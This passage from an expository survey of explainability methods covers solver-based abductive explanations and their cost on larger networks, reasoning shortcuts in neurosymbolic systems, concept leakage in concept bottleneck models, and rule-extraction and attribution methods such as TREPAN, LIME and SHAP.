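A solver finds such a set by looking for a contradiction. The engineer gives it the network's constraints and the false statement that the output differs from the actual one, all as hard constraints, which the solver must satisfy. The engineer then adds one soft constraint for each feature, stating that the feature has its actual value. Together the constraints contradict each other, because the network gives the actual output on the actual input. The solver then finds a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones but no longer does if any member is removed. The features in that subset form an abductive explanation.

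The simplest procedure removes one soft constraint at a time. If the contradiction remains, the feature was unnecessary and the procedure leaves its constraint out permanently. If the contradiction disappears, the solver has found an input that agrees with v on the remaining features but produces a different output, so the procedure puts the constraint back. After one pass through the features, the remaining set is minimal.

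### From the answer back to the pixels

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* uses this technique twice, working backwards from the answer. In its main example, a network reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, one digit at a time, and a rule concludes that the first number is not greater than the second. If the digits are a₁a₂a₃ and b₁b₂b₃, the hard constraint is the opposite of that conclusion:

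4a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ > 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃

The soft constraints are the six readings. The solver finds that a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 1 are enough for a contradiction, whatever the other four digits are, because a number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and a number that starts with 1 is at least 4. There are other minimal sets. The three zeros of the first number would also suffice, since zero is not greater than any binary number. The researchers chose a solver that returns the smallest set.

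Next, the method looks for pixels in the images of the two leading digits that guarantee the network will classify them as 0 and 1. The hard constraints now include the network itself, and Marabou, a program that proves statements about networks, does the reasoning. If the pixels in both sets stay fixed, the network will still classify the two digits as 0 and 1 however the other pixels change, so the rule will give the same conclusion. The method requires the network to classify each image independently, which ensures that the combined set of pixels is minimal if each part is.

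This carries the explanation past where the derivation stopped, but it does so by treating each reading as settled. In the digit-addition example, the method could find pixels that guarantee 3 remains the network's first choice, but it would not explain why the probability was 0.9 rather than 0.6.

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of task: comparing binary numbers, deciding whether a string of handwritten digits fitted a pattern, and finding the length of the shortest path on a 25-cell grid from a Pac-Man-like figure to a flag, avoiding eight ghosts. The networks inside the neurosymbolic systems were small, with two layers of 10 units for the digits and one layer of 128 for the grid. For comparison, they trained purely neural networks on the same tasks, some with layers of several thousand units. The neurosymbolic systems were right on at least 99.5% of test cases in every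 task. The accuracy of the purely neural networks ranged from 89.2% on the grid to 99.1% on one of the patterns.

To explain why a path on the grid has at least a certain length, the solver keeps the figure and the flag and finds the ghosts that matter. The paper describes this informally as removing the ghosts one by one. A ghost is irrelevant if removing it does not make the shortest path shorter. The method then looks for the pixels behind each remaining cell. The table gives the averages for images of 10,000 pixels. SHAP, a widely used method, scores each feature's contribution to an output but offers no guarantee.

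| What produced the explanation | Pixels in it | Time | Range of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver for rules and network, ε = 1 | 1,617 | 8 min 13 s | every possible image |
| Solver for rules and network, ε = 0.2 | 1,033 | 10 min 4 s | images near the actual one |
| Solver for rules, SHAP for network | 1,728 | 1 s | rules only |
| SHAP on the whole neurosymbolic system | 456 | 20 h 45 min | none |
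| SHAP on the purely neural network | 7,038 | 5 min 14 s | none |

Most of the narrowing happens in the symbolic step, which selected 17.8% of the grid's cells on average. The explanation that holds for every possible image contained 16.2% of the pixels, so the solver could discard only about a tenth of the pixels in the selected cells. On strings of ten digits, it discarded about two fifths of the pixels in the relevant images. For the grid, the explanation of why the network read a cell as a ghost is therefore nearly the whole picture of the ghost.

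The comparison with purely neural networks has two weaknesses. Those networks were too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time, so the researchers could only use SHAP on them. The researchers also judged the results partly by common sense. In one example, they fault SHAP for emphasising the first digit of a string because that digit was irrelevant under the pattern. But the purely neural network was not given the pattern. It learned from examples and may have relied on the first digit, in which case SHAP's explanation would be correct.

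### The cost of larger networks

Proving a statement about a network is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Each unit can double the number of cases, and explaining an image may require a separate proof for every pixel. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, write that exact minimal explanations are difficult to obtain when a network has more than tens of nonlinear units or its inputs have more than a few features.

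They tried a network with about 230,000 such units and 17 million parameters, and gave the verifier 60 seconds for each query. A standard explanation took four hours on average for a handwritten digit and seven for a small colour photograph. The explanation of a digit contained 452 of its 784 pixels. The verifier never found a change that altered the network's answer. Every pixel in those explanations was included because the verifier ran out of time, which is no evidence that the network needed that pixel.

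De Palma and colleagues propose separating these cases. Their method sorts the pixels into those that provably make no difference, those for which the verifier found a change that flips the answer, and those that remain unknown. It lets the unknown pixels keep varying in later queries, which makes flips easier to find. On the same network, this reduced the average time to 74 minutes for a digit and 109 minutes for a photograph. The average digit's explanation now contained 457 pixels, of which 207 had a known flip. The guarantee still holds if these pixels and the unknown ones are all fixed, but nobody knows how many of the unknown ones are unnecessary. These averages come from only three images each, and the network had been trained specifically for provable robustness.

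*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by replacing most of the exact proofs with quick, conservative estimates. It also aims to discard many pixels at once, which is risky because two features that are each harmless alone can still change the output together. Suppose each of the applicant's incomes can vary by 300 euros. Either can change alone without removing the label, but if last month's falls to 2,700 and this month's rises to 1,300, the gap is only 1,400 and the label is removed. To avoid such errors, FAME calculates the most that each pixel could contribute to making a rival answer win. It adds up these contributions for a batch of pixels and discards the batch only if the total is too small for any rival to win.

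For one network that reads traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds, while those of VeriX+, the leading earlier method, averaged 338 pixels and took 185 seconds. FAME's explanations were also smaller on two of the other three networks compared, but larger on the third, at 333 pixels against 313. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, on small colour photographs. They acknowledge that the estimates become less precise as networks get deeper, so a fast explanation of a deep network may include many unnecessary pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead reduces the computation by first finding an explanation on a smaller, simplified network and then refining it.

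These are large improvements on what solvers could handle a few years ago. But large language models have billions of parameters, and De Palma and colleagues' method covers only networks built from max(0, z) units. Researchers can also fit a smaller model to a large network and compute formal explanations for the smaller model, but Boumazouza and colleagues warn that the guarantee may then not hold for the original network.

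### How much the guarantee tells a reader

Where the proofs do finish, an abductive explanation is better evidence than a score, because its guarantee has no exceptions within the stated region. It answers part of the dependence question by establishing that the output can change only if at least one of the listed features changes, but it does not identify which changes would be enough. An applicant who learns that her refusal depends on both incomes still does not know what income would get her the loan. The inputs that the solver finds when a proof fails can help identify such changes. For one handwritten digit, De Palma and colleagues show that the pixels with known flips pointed to a recognisable change of one digit into another.

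The order in which the solver tries the pixels also affects the explanation. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that if the solver starts at the top left of an image, it discards pixels there first and the explanation ends up mostly towards the bottom. The researchers therefore started with dark pixels and pixels far from the centre, and they report that the explanations looked better. Someone who saw these pictures might conclude that the network pays attention to the strokes of a digit, when the search order had favoured that result. When De Palma and colleagues compared search orders on traffic signs, using the same network and images, explanations averaged 352 pixels with one order and 737 with another. Boumazouza and colleagues call the problem circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed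 to find out.

The region covered by the guarantee is a compromise between including realistic changes to an image and keeping the explanation small. In the tests of FAME on handwritten digits, ε was 0.05, so each pixel could change by a twentieth of the range from black to white. That guarantee does not cover the same digit written with a thicker pen or shifted to one side. Extending the region to every possible image brings in static that no camera will produce, and the explanation must contain enough pixels to hold for those images too. On strings of six digits, the average explanation grew from 328 pixels with ε = 0.3 to 571 pixels when the region included every possible image.

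How useful the result is to a person also depends on the features. The lender's features have names, so a set such as "last month's income and this month's income" is easy to understand. A set of several hundred pixels shows where in the image the guarantee comes from, but not what the network detected there. That might be a closed loop, a dark centre or something people have no word for.

An abductive explanation also does not answer the mechanism question, because its definition refers only to which inputs give which outputs. The lender's two networks give the same output for every pair of incomes, so they have exactly the same abductive explanations for every applicant and every ε, even though only one of them has a unit that measures a fall in income. The earlier argument from identical outputs covered methods that receive only inputs and outputs. It also applies here, because the solver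 uses the weights only to work out which outputs are possible, and a stored table of all the outputs would give the same explanations.

The solver's log does contain some information about the inside of the network. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues use splits a proof into cases according to whether a particular unit is active, so its log mentions many units by number. But it splits on the units that are likely to make the proof easier, and the log establishes that no input in the region changes the output. Some log entries may be clues to how the network reached that output, but finding out would require a separate investigation of those units.

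## Whether the symbols mean what their labels say

A derivation can be valid at every step and still start from a false premise. If a car's network labels a pedestrian "red light", the derivation "red light, therefore stop" reaches the right answer from a false premise. So even when we use derivations only to justify an answer, which they otherwise do well, it matters whether the symbols mean what their labels say.

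### The argument from labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that labels make symbolic models look easier to understand than they are. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The model's mathematics does not depend on the words, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would give the same results. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise, which both vary with the season, affect a person's sleep and the next day's work. Wentworth thinks interpretability is the task of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and that a node labeled "tree" is no easier to check against real trees than a neuron is.

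In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticised programmers who named a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that their program understood something. He suggested that they call the procedure "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood.

If we remove the labels, the car's rule becomes "if A or B, then C". The derivation "A, therefore C" is still valid, so its validity is no evidence that A has anything to do with red lights. That evidence has to come from the neural component, which determines when A is true.

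A commenter on Wentworth's essay agrees with the point but finds the title too strong. The commenter argues that a model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, although nobody could interpret either if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion. This argument partly applies to the systems discussed here, because their symbolic layers often use few symbols. An engineer can test a network's "pedestrian" output on a thousand photographs, but cannot test each of its millions of weights in a similar way.

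Another reply is that people can have good reason to trust a label without looking inside the network. They might know that a certain training method produces correct concepts, or have tested the concepts thoroughly. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what training methods do, which researchers have studied in some detail.

### Twenty-six wrong assignments for one rule

In ordinary logic programming, the programmer decides what each symbol stands for and uses it accordingly. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) warn in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that people tend to expect the same of neurosymbolic systems. But these systems usually learn from final answers alone, because having people annotate every concept in every image is expensive. The network can then use the symbols in any way that produces the right answers. A wrong assignment of meanings to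 concepts that still yields correct answers is called a reasoning shortcut.

To define this formally, write c for the true concepts in a situation and α(c) for the concepts that the trained network predicts there. As before, R is the symbolic layer. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if

R(α(c)) = R(c) for every c in the training data, but α(c) ≠ c for some c.

The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that meet the first condition, minus one for the correct function. This count assumes that each input determines which concepts are present, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the network can learn any assignment. It includes only deterministic assignments, in which the network always predicts the same concepts, with certainty, for the same situation.

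Take the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and suppose the training data contain all four possible situations. An empty road with no red light is the only situation in which the car may go, so the network has to predict it correctly. Each of the other three requires the car to stop, and the car will stop whether the network predicts a pedestrian, a red light or both. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments with perfect answers, of which 26 are wrong. Here are the correct assignment and two of the wrong ones:

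| In front of the car | Correct | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Red light | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Both | both | both | red light |

More photographs of the same four situations would not help, because all 27 assignments would give the right answers on those too. Larger problems have far more shortcuts. Suppose the network must also predict "green light", and the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations of concepts then mean "stop", so there are 7⁷ − 1, or 823,542, wrong assignments.

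A network can also blend assignments, such as by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each, which creates infinitely many more shortcuts. But Marconato and colleagues report that in probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no blended ones either. In that case, any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the correct concepts, at least for the situations in its training data.

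### When the rules change

A shortcut may go unnoticed until someone uses the concepts for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the car's network into an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network has swapped the two labels, it labels a pedestrian as a red light. The symbolic layer then correctly applies the emergency rule for red lights, so the ambulance does not stop for the pedestrian.

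Of the 26 wrong assignments, 15 would make the ambulance drive towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another 8 would only make it stop needlessly at a red light when nobody was in the road. The remaining 3 also give correct answers under the emergency rule, so they would be detected only if the rules changed again.

The same problem affects formal proofs about a system. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true. If the network has swapped the labels for pedestrians and red lights, the proof is still correct, but it shows that the car stops for red lights. In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024), Bembenek and Murray say that a network has symbol correctness if the symbols it predicts match the true symbolic description of the input. A conclusion about the symbol "pedestrian" is then also a conclusion about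 pedestrians, so it applies to the whole system, not just the symbolic layer. They argue that explaining such a system requires symbol correctness, but that training for it is generally impossible because the true symbols are unknown.

Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts leave a system's accuracy and its compliance with the rules unchanged. Someone who needs only correct decisions can therefore tolerate them if the rules and conditions will stay the same. But anyone who reads the derivation to find out why the car stopped will get a false answer.

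### How often trained networks learn shortcuts

Counting shortcuts shows how many wrong assignments training allows, but networks might still tend to learn the correct concepts in practice. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested this on two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. The tasks were adding two handwritten digits and deciding whether the number of ones among three bits was odd or even. For each of three methods (DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and a training penalty called the Semantic Loss), they kept training networks until 30 of them fitted the answers almost perfectly.

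All of these networks had learned a shortcut on the bits. On the digits, 96.7% had learned one with DeepProbLog, 100% with Logic Tensor Networks and 82.9% with the Semantic Loss. The digit networks processed both digits together, so they could label a 3 and a 4 as a 2 and a 5 without changing the sum. When the networks processed each digit separately, none learned a shortcut with any of the three methods.

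The 2026 overview explains why separate processing works for addition. If the same network reads each digit on its own, it must give the same reading to two identical images. Two threes add up to 6, and no other digit added to itself makes 6, so the network has to read a three as 3. The argument does not work for every rule. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right, because swapping both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

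Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In one test, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd digits. A sum such as 12 can come from either kind of pair, so the networks could swap the two groups and still get every training sum right. In another test, the training data contained only three pairs, and the networks had to give the sum, the product or both.

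The third test used BDD-OIA, a collection of images of real driving scenes. The system had to predict four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left, from 21 concepts. The table gives F1 scores for DeepProbLog, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | What training used | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | sums | 85.1 | 0.1 |
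| Even or odd pairs | sums, concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | sums, concept labels, entropy term | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Three pairs | sums | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs | products | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Three pairs | sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | actions, entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving | actions, concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The entropy term rewards the network for using all the values of a concept about equally often. With the Semantic Loss, the gap on the even and odd pairs was larger still, with scores of 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. A person reading one of those derivations would usually see two wrong digits that add up to the correct sum.

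The driving results are harder to interpret, because some of the concepts may be difficult to recognise however the network is trained. A network trained only on concept labels had a concept score of 60.3, compared with 39.4 for the network trained only on actions. The effect of learning from actions alone is therefore better measured against 60.3 than against 100. Even so, the researchers found that for some actions the network trained only on actions gave every scene the same combination of concepts, as one would expect from a shortcut.

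All of these tests are benchmarks. The 2026 overview says it is hard to estimate how common shortcuts are in practical applications, although published experiments contain many examples.

### What removes shortcuts, and at what price

According to the counting formula, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the situations in the training data, the training objective, and the assignments that the network's design allows it to learn. The car example is simple enough that we can work out the effect of changing each of these.

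| Condition | Change | Wrong assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| | No change | 26 |
| Rules | Train on the emergency rule as well | 3 |
| Rules | Require a different action in each situation | 0 |
| Data | Leave out scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light | 35 |
| Objective | Label the concepts in scenes with only a pedestrian | 8 |
| Objective | Label the concepts in all scenes | 0 |
| Objective | Require the network to reconstruct the scene from its concepts | 5 |
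| Design | Let each concept depend only on its own part of the scene | 0 |

Labelling the concepts, known as concept supervision, is the most direct remedy. But the labels can be expensive, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a sufficiently flexible network might be right about the labelled combinations and wrong about the others. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are more than two million combinations. A large general-purpose model can supply labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues caution that such models make mistakes even about basic concepts. On the driving task, concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the answer score by about 3. They failed for left turns because the annotations for the relevant concepts were poor.

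Training a network on several tasks at once can give its symbols their intended meanings if the tasks rule out each other's shortcuts. In an example from the overview, a network learns from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. It can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1. If it must also give the products, that shortcut fails, because 3 × 6 is not 20. The network could still swap 4 with 5 or 2 with 3, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the correct reading remains. Adding a pair with one digit from each sum, such as 4 and 2, would rule out both swaps. Asking which digit is larger, instead of asking for the product, helps less because a different shortcut gets both the sums and the comparisons right. Each additional task also needs its own answers for training.

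Changing the rules takes little effort if an expert knows what to add. In the driving example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together would help to separate red lights from pedestrians, provided the data include pedestrians at green lights. But adding anything to the rule for addition would turn it into a different operation.

Requiring a network to reconstruct its input stops it from merging different situations but not from swapping them, so 5 of the car's 26 wrong assignments remain. Street scenes are also much harder to reconstruct than handwritten digits. The last remedy in the table requires someone to separate the part of the image that might contain a pedestrian from the part that might contain a traffic light. That takes either annotations or another network to find the objects, which can also make mistakes.

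Another approach, which takes less work, is to train the network without fixing what its symbols mean, then infer their meanings by comparing its predictions with a few labelled examples. This can work if the network has only swapped meanings between symbols, because someone can then rename them. But if it has merged two meanings into one symbol, as in 21 of the car's 26 wrong assignments, renaming the symbol won't recover the difference.

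Developers can also use a model that did not learn the concepts from the final answers. The leaf-identification system described earlier could prompt a general-purpose model for a leaf's shape and texture. That model learned these words from other data, so the plant rules create no pressure to swap their meanings. It can still make recognition errors, as with the metal cylinder that Gemini described as rubber, but engineers can measure these on labelled images.

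### Finding out which symbols to distrust

Realistic problems have too many possible assignments for anyone to count the shortcuts by hand. rsbench, a benchmark library from 2024, includes a tool called countrss that builds a logical formula with one solution for each assignment that fits. A program then estimates the number of solutions. The tool needs only the rules and a description of the data, so developers can use it before training. But it assumes that the network processes separate objects separately, because the formula would otherwise be too large for current solvers.

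Developers who have concept labels can compare a trained network's concept predictions with them directly. rsbench also measures concept collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that the network never uses. The merged assignment in the car example uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped assignment uses all four, so its collapse is 0, even though it would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian.

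Without concept labels, developers can train several networks and see where they disagree. A method called *bears* trains networks to reach the same answers through different concepts, then averages their predictions. If half of the networks label a pedestrian "pedestrian" and the other half "red light", the average gives each label a probability of 0.5. Concepts that the answers determine, such as "green light" in the overview's example, keep a high probability. The average does not identify the right label, but it lets a user see that the stated reason for stopping is unreliable. Neurosymbolic systems without such a method tend to assign very high probabilities even to wrong concepts.

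Besides training several networks, this method requires the system to represent the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts, which takes more computation. Many neurosymbolic systems save that computation by treating concepts as independent. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have a probability of 0.5, such a system calculates the probability that the car should stop as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though every network in the group gave stopping a probability of 1. Agreement among the networks also doesn't prove that a concept is correct, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

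### When a label carries extra information

Even a concept that is always correct can mislead a reader of the explanation. A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the answer. Unlike in the systems discussed so far, people usually label the concepts in its training data, and its second stage is usually also learned rather than written as rules.

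Suppose such a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species that both have black wings. It gives the concept "black wings" a score of 0.97 for one species and 0.91 for the other. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept prediction is always correct. But the second stage can learn that a score above 0.94 means the first species. The model's explanation is then "black wings", which is true of both species and so cannot be the reason for choosing one of them.

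This is called leakage, meaning that a predicted concept carries information beyond what its label says. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct answer, there is leakage about the answer when

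I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

In the bird example, the true concept gives no information about the species, so I(C; Y) = 0 bits. The score identifies the species completely, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit. A score can also leak information about a different concept, for instance when the score for "black wings" gives more information about the beak than the true wing colour does. Real scores vary continuously, and some models use a long list of numbers for each concept, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

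If the second stage received only "yes" or "no", it could not use the difference between 0.97 and 0.91. But some designs let extra information through on purpose, such as hybrid concept bottleneck models, which have a side channel that sends unlabelled numbers to the second stage along with the concepts.

Correct labels also do not show what the network relied on to produce them. Espinosa Zarlenga cites 2021 research that used maps of influential pixels and concluded that a concept predictor can be accurate even when it relies on features that do not belong to the concept. For example, a network might recognise black wings partly from the bird's surroundings. So even if premise 3 holds, the question of what each symbol depends on remains open.

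### Whether leakage can be harmless

Most researchers who write about leakage want to get rid of it. As Espinosa Zarlenga summarises their case, a leaking model no longer relies only on known concepts, so a user cannot work out from the concepts how it reached its answer. Correcting a concept by hand may also have unpredictable effects, because the correction can erase the hidden information. And a model that relies on accidental patterns in that information may fail when conditions change.

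Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict ban on leakage would make many of these models impractical, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model restricted to the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles if the list omits "scales". In tests on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy as the list of concepts got shorter. Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics call leaking models uninterpretable without saying how they would measure interpretability. The paper proposes to judge a model by whether its answers and concepts are accurate and whether its answers improve when people correct its concepts, and it considers leakage benign if it harms none of these.

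On this view, no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. This seems to confuse explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct answer. If a model without leakage has no concept for scales, it may call a lizard a mammal, but its listed concepts fully explain that mistake. In a leaking model, the listed concepts do not fully explain even the correct answers, though benign leakage may well be worth having for the sake of accuracy.

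The claim about corrections is easier to test. Espinosa Zarlenga names two conditions under which leakage should be benign. One is sufficiency, which requires the side channel Z to hold all the information about the answer that is in the input X but not in the concepts:

I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The other is localisation, which requires that the information a concept contributes to the answer be in that concept's own score and not spread over the side channel. To encourage benign leakage, the paper recommends training the model to answer correctly when all of its concepts are set to their true values.

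### Correcting only some of the concepts

In practice, a model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person will check only a few of them. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) studies what happens in that case. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote it, so it partly revises the earlier proposal.

They prove that the two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. For any small departure from perfect sufficiency and any amount of harm, they can construct a case in which localisation holds exactly and correcting the concept increases the average error by more than that amount. This can happen because the second stage learns from the concepts and the side channel together. Suppose the model often misses the hooked beak of a certain species, but the side channel contains other signs of that species. The second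 stage learns to identify the species from "no hooked beak" together with those signs. If an expert then corrects the beak, the second stage receives a combination that was rare in training and may give a worse answer.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts each and trained three hybrid models for each list. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and recorded the average error after each correction. They counted an order as harmful if the error ever rose above its starting level.

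Without special training, correcting all the concepts increased the average error by 0.0198. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended, correcting them all reduced the error by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders in which they were corrected still raised the error at some point. The researchers then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. This reduced the proportion of harmful orders to 51.4%, and the average largest increase in error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. With all three kinds of training, the models named the right species in about 78% of cases.

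The remaining harm was therefore small, although it occurred in more than half of the orders. It was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species. But the orders were random, and a real expert would probably start with the concepts that looked most doubtful or most important. The experiments do not show whether that would make harmful corrections more or less common.

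## Rules and feature scores fitted to a network's outputs

A derivation starts from a symbol such as "unstable income". To explain how the symbol depends on the input, researchers often fit something simpler to the network's outputs, such as a list of rules or a score for each input feature. Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extract symbols from trained networks. Such work has levelled off since 2020, while research that builds symbols into the system has grown faster.

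### Rules from outside and inside the network

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first rule-extraction method to 1988, well before the current interest in explanation. Most later surveys follow *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) in classifying methods by how much they use of the network's internals. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and find rules that fit its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods produce rules for each unit and then combine them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce rules only for the network as a whole.

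A decompositional method applied to the lender's original network could show that the label "unstable income" appears when either the rise unit or the fall unit exceeds 1,500. It could also show that the fall unit exceeds 1,500 when this month's income is more than 1,500 euros below last month's, and that the rise unit exceeds 1,500 when this month's income is more than 1,500 euros above last month's. Together, these give the rule "if the two incomes differ by more than 1,500 euros, the income is unstable". A pedagogical method could produce the same final rule without identifying the rise and fall units. The rules about units therefore partly answer the mechanism question, while the final rule answers only the dependence question.

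Rules about units are hard to obtain from larger networks. Decompositional methods assume that each unit has a few distinct states, such as "above 1,500" and "not above 1,500", but many units may have no such threshold. The rule sets can also be too long to read. El Mekkaoui and her co-authors found that most extraction methods suit only shallow networks.

### Growing a tree from queries

TREPAN, a pedagogical method from the mid-1990s, builds a decision tree that imitates a network. Ordinary tree-learning programs have a fixed set of examples, so they choose the tests near the bottom of a tree using very few of them. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and having the network classify them (Craven and Shavlik, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*).

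1. The network classifies its own training examples, and the tree starts as a single node that contains them all.
2. The program picks the node where a further test could improve fidelity most. It multiplies the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those that the tree gets wrong, meaning that it disagrees with the network. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 20% wrong, scores 0.06 and goes ahead of one that 10% reach, with half wrong, which scores 0.05.
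3. The program generates random inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to that node, until it has at least 1,000 examples there. It draws each feature's value separately, from the range of values that the feature takes in the training data.
4. It finds the single test that best separates the network's classes, then tries to extend it to a test of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
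5. A new branch ends if the program is 95% confident that the network puts at least 95% of the inputs there in the same class. Otherwise the branch joins the queue for further tests. The whole tree stops growing at 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks, using networks with at most one layer of 40 hidden units. They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples kept out of training. C4.5 is a program that learns a tree directly from the data.

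| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data, but that does not necessarily make them good explanations of the network. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the examples. Since there are only two classes, either the tree or the network was right each time, and the accuracies imply that the tree was right in about two fifths of these cases. When a surrogate is right and the network is wrong, the surrogate gives a reason for an answer that the network did not produce.

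### Fitting a line around one input

A tree small enough to read may not be able to describe a large network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore propose explaining one output at a time, using a simple model that only has to be right about similar inputs. Their method is called LIME. If g is the network and x is the input, LIME looks for the surrogate h that minimises

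L(g, h, π_x) + Ω(h)

The first term measures how badly h matches g on inputs near x, and the second measures how complicated h is. In practice, h is a weighted sum of a few features. LIME finds h in four steps, shown here for a text.

1. Perturb: make many copies of the text, each with some of its words removed at random.
2. Query: run the network on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight: give each copy z the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ counts 0.37 as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts only 0.02 as much.
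4. Fit: select a fixed number of words, say six, and find the weights for them that make the sum of π_x(z) · (g(z) − h(z))² over all copies as small as possible.

For images, the method greys out patches instead of removing words.

Ribeiro and his co-authors applied LIME to a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 22% of the messages contained the word "Posting", and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME identified the words the classifier's output depended on for that message, and the word counts in the training data helped to explain how that dependence arose.

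A version of LIME for numbers shows what "near x" means. For the applicant whose income fell from 3,000 euros last month to 1,000 this month, a line fitted to nearby incomes would show the gap growing by one euro for each extra euro earned last month and shrinking by one for each extra euro earned this month. This is correct until her income this month passes 3,000 euros. If she had earned 5,000 this month, the line would predict a gap of −2,000, but the network computes 2,000 and still labels her income unstable. With a much larger σ, the fit would include many people whose income rose, and the line would flatten until neither month seemed to matter.

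Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a line may fit badly even close to the input. The chosen features may also be unable to express what the model relies on. For instance, no set of patches can explain why a model classifies every sepia-toned picture as "retro".

### Dividing an output among the features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also gives each feature a score, but it calculates the scores with a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Write v(S) for the network's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the other features vary as they do among applicants in general. If F is the set of all features, the score of feature i is

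φ_i = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket is the change in the average output when someone who knows the features in S also learns feature i. The factor in front averages these changes over all the orders in which one could learn the features. With two features there are only two orders, so each change counts for half.

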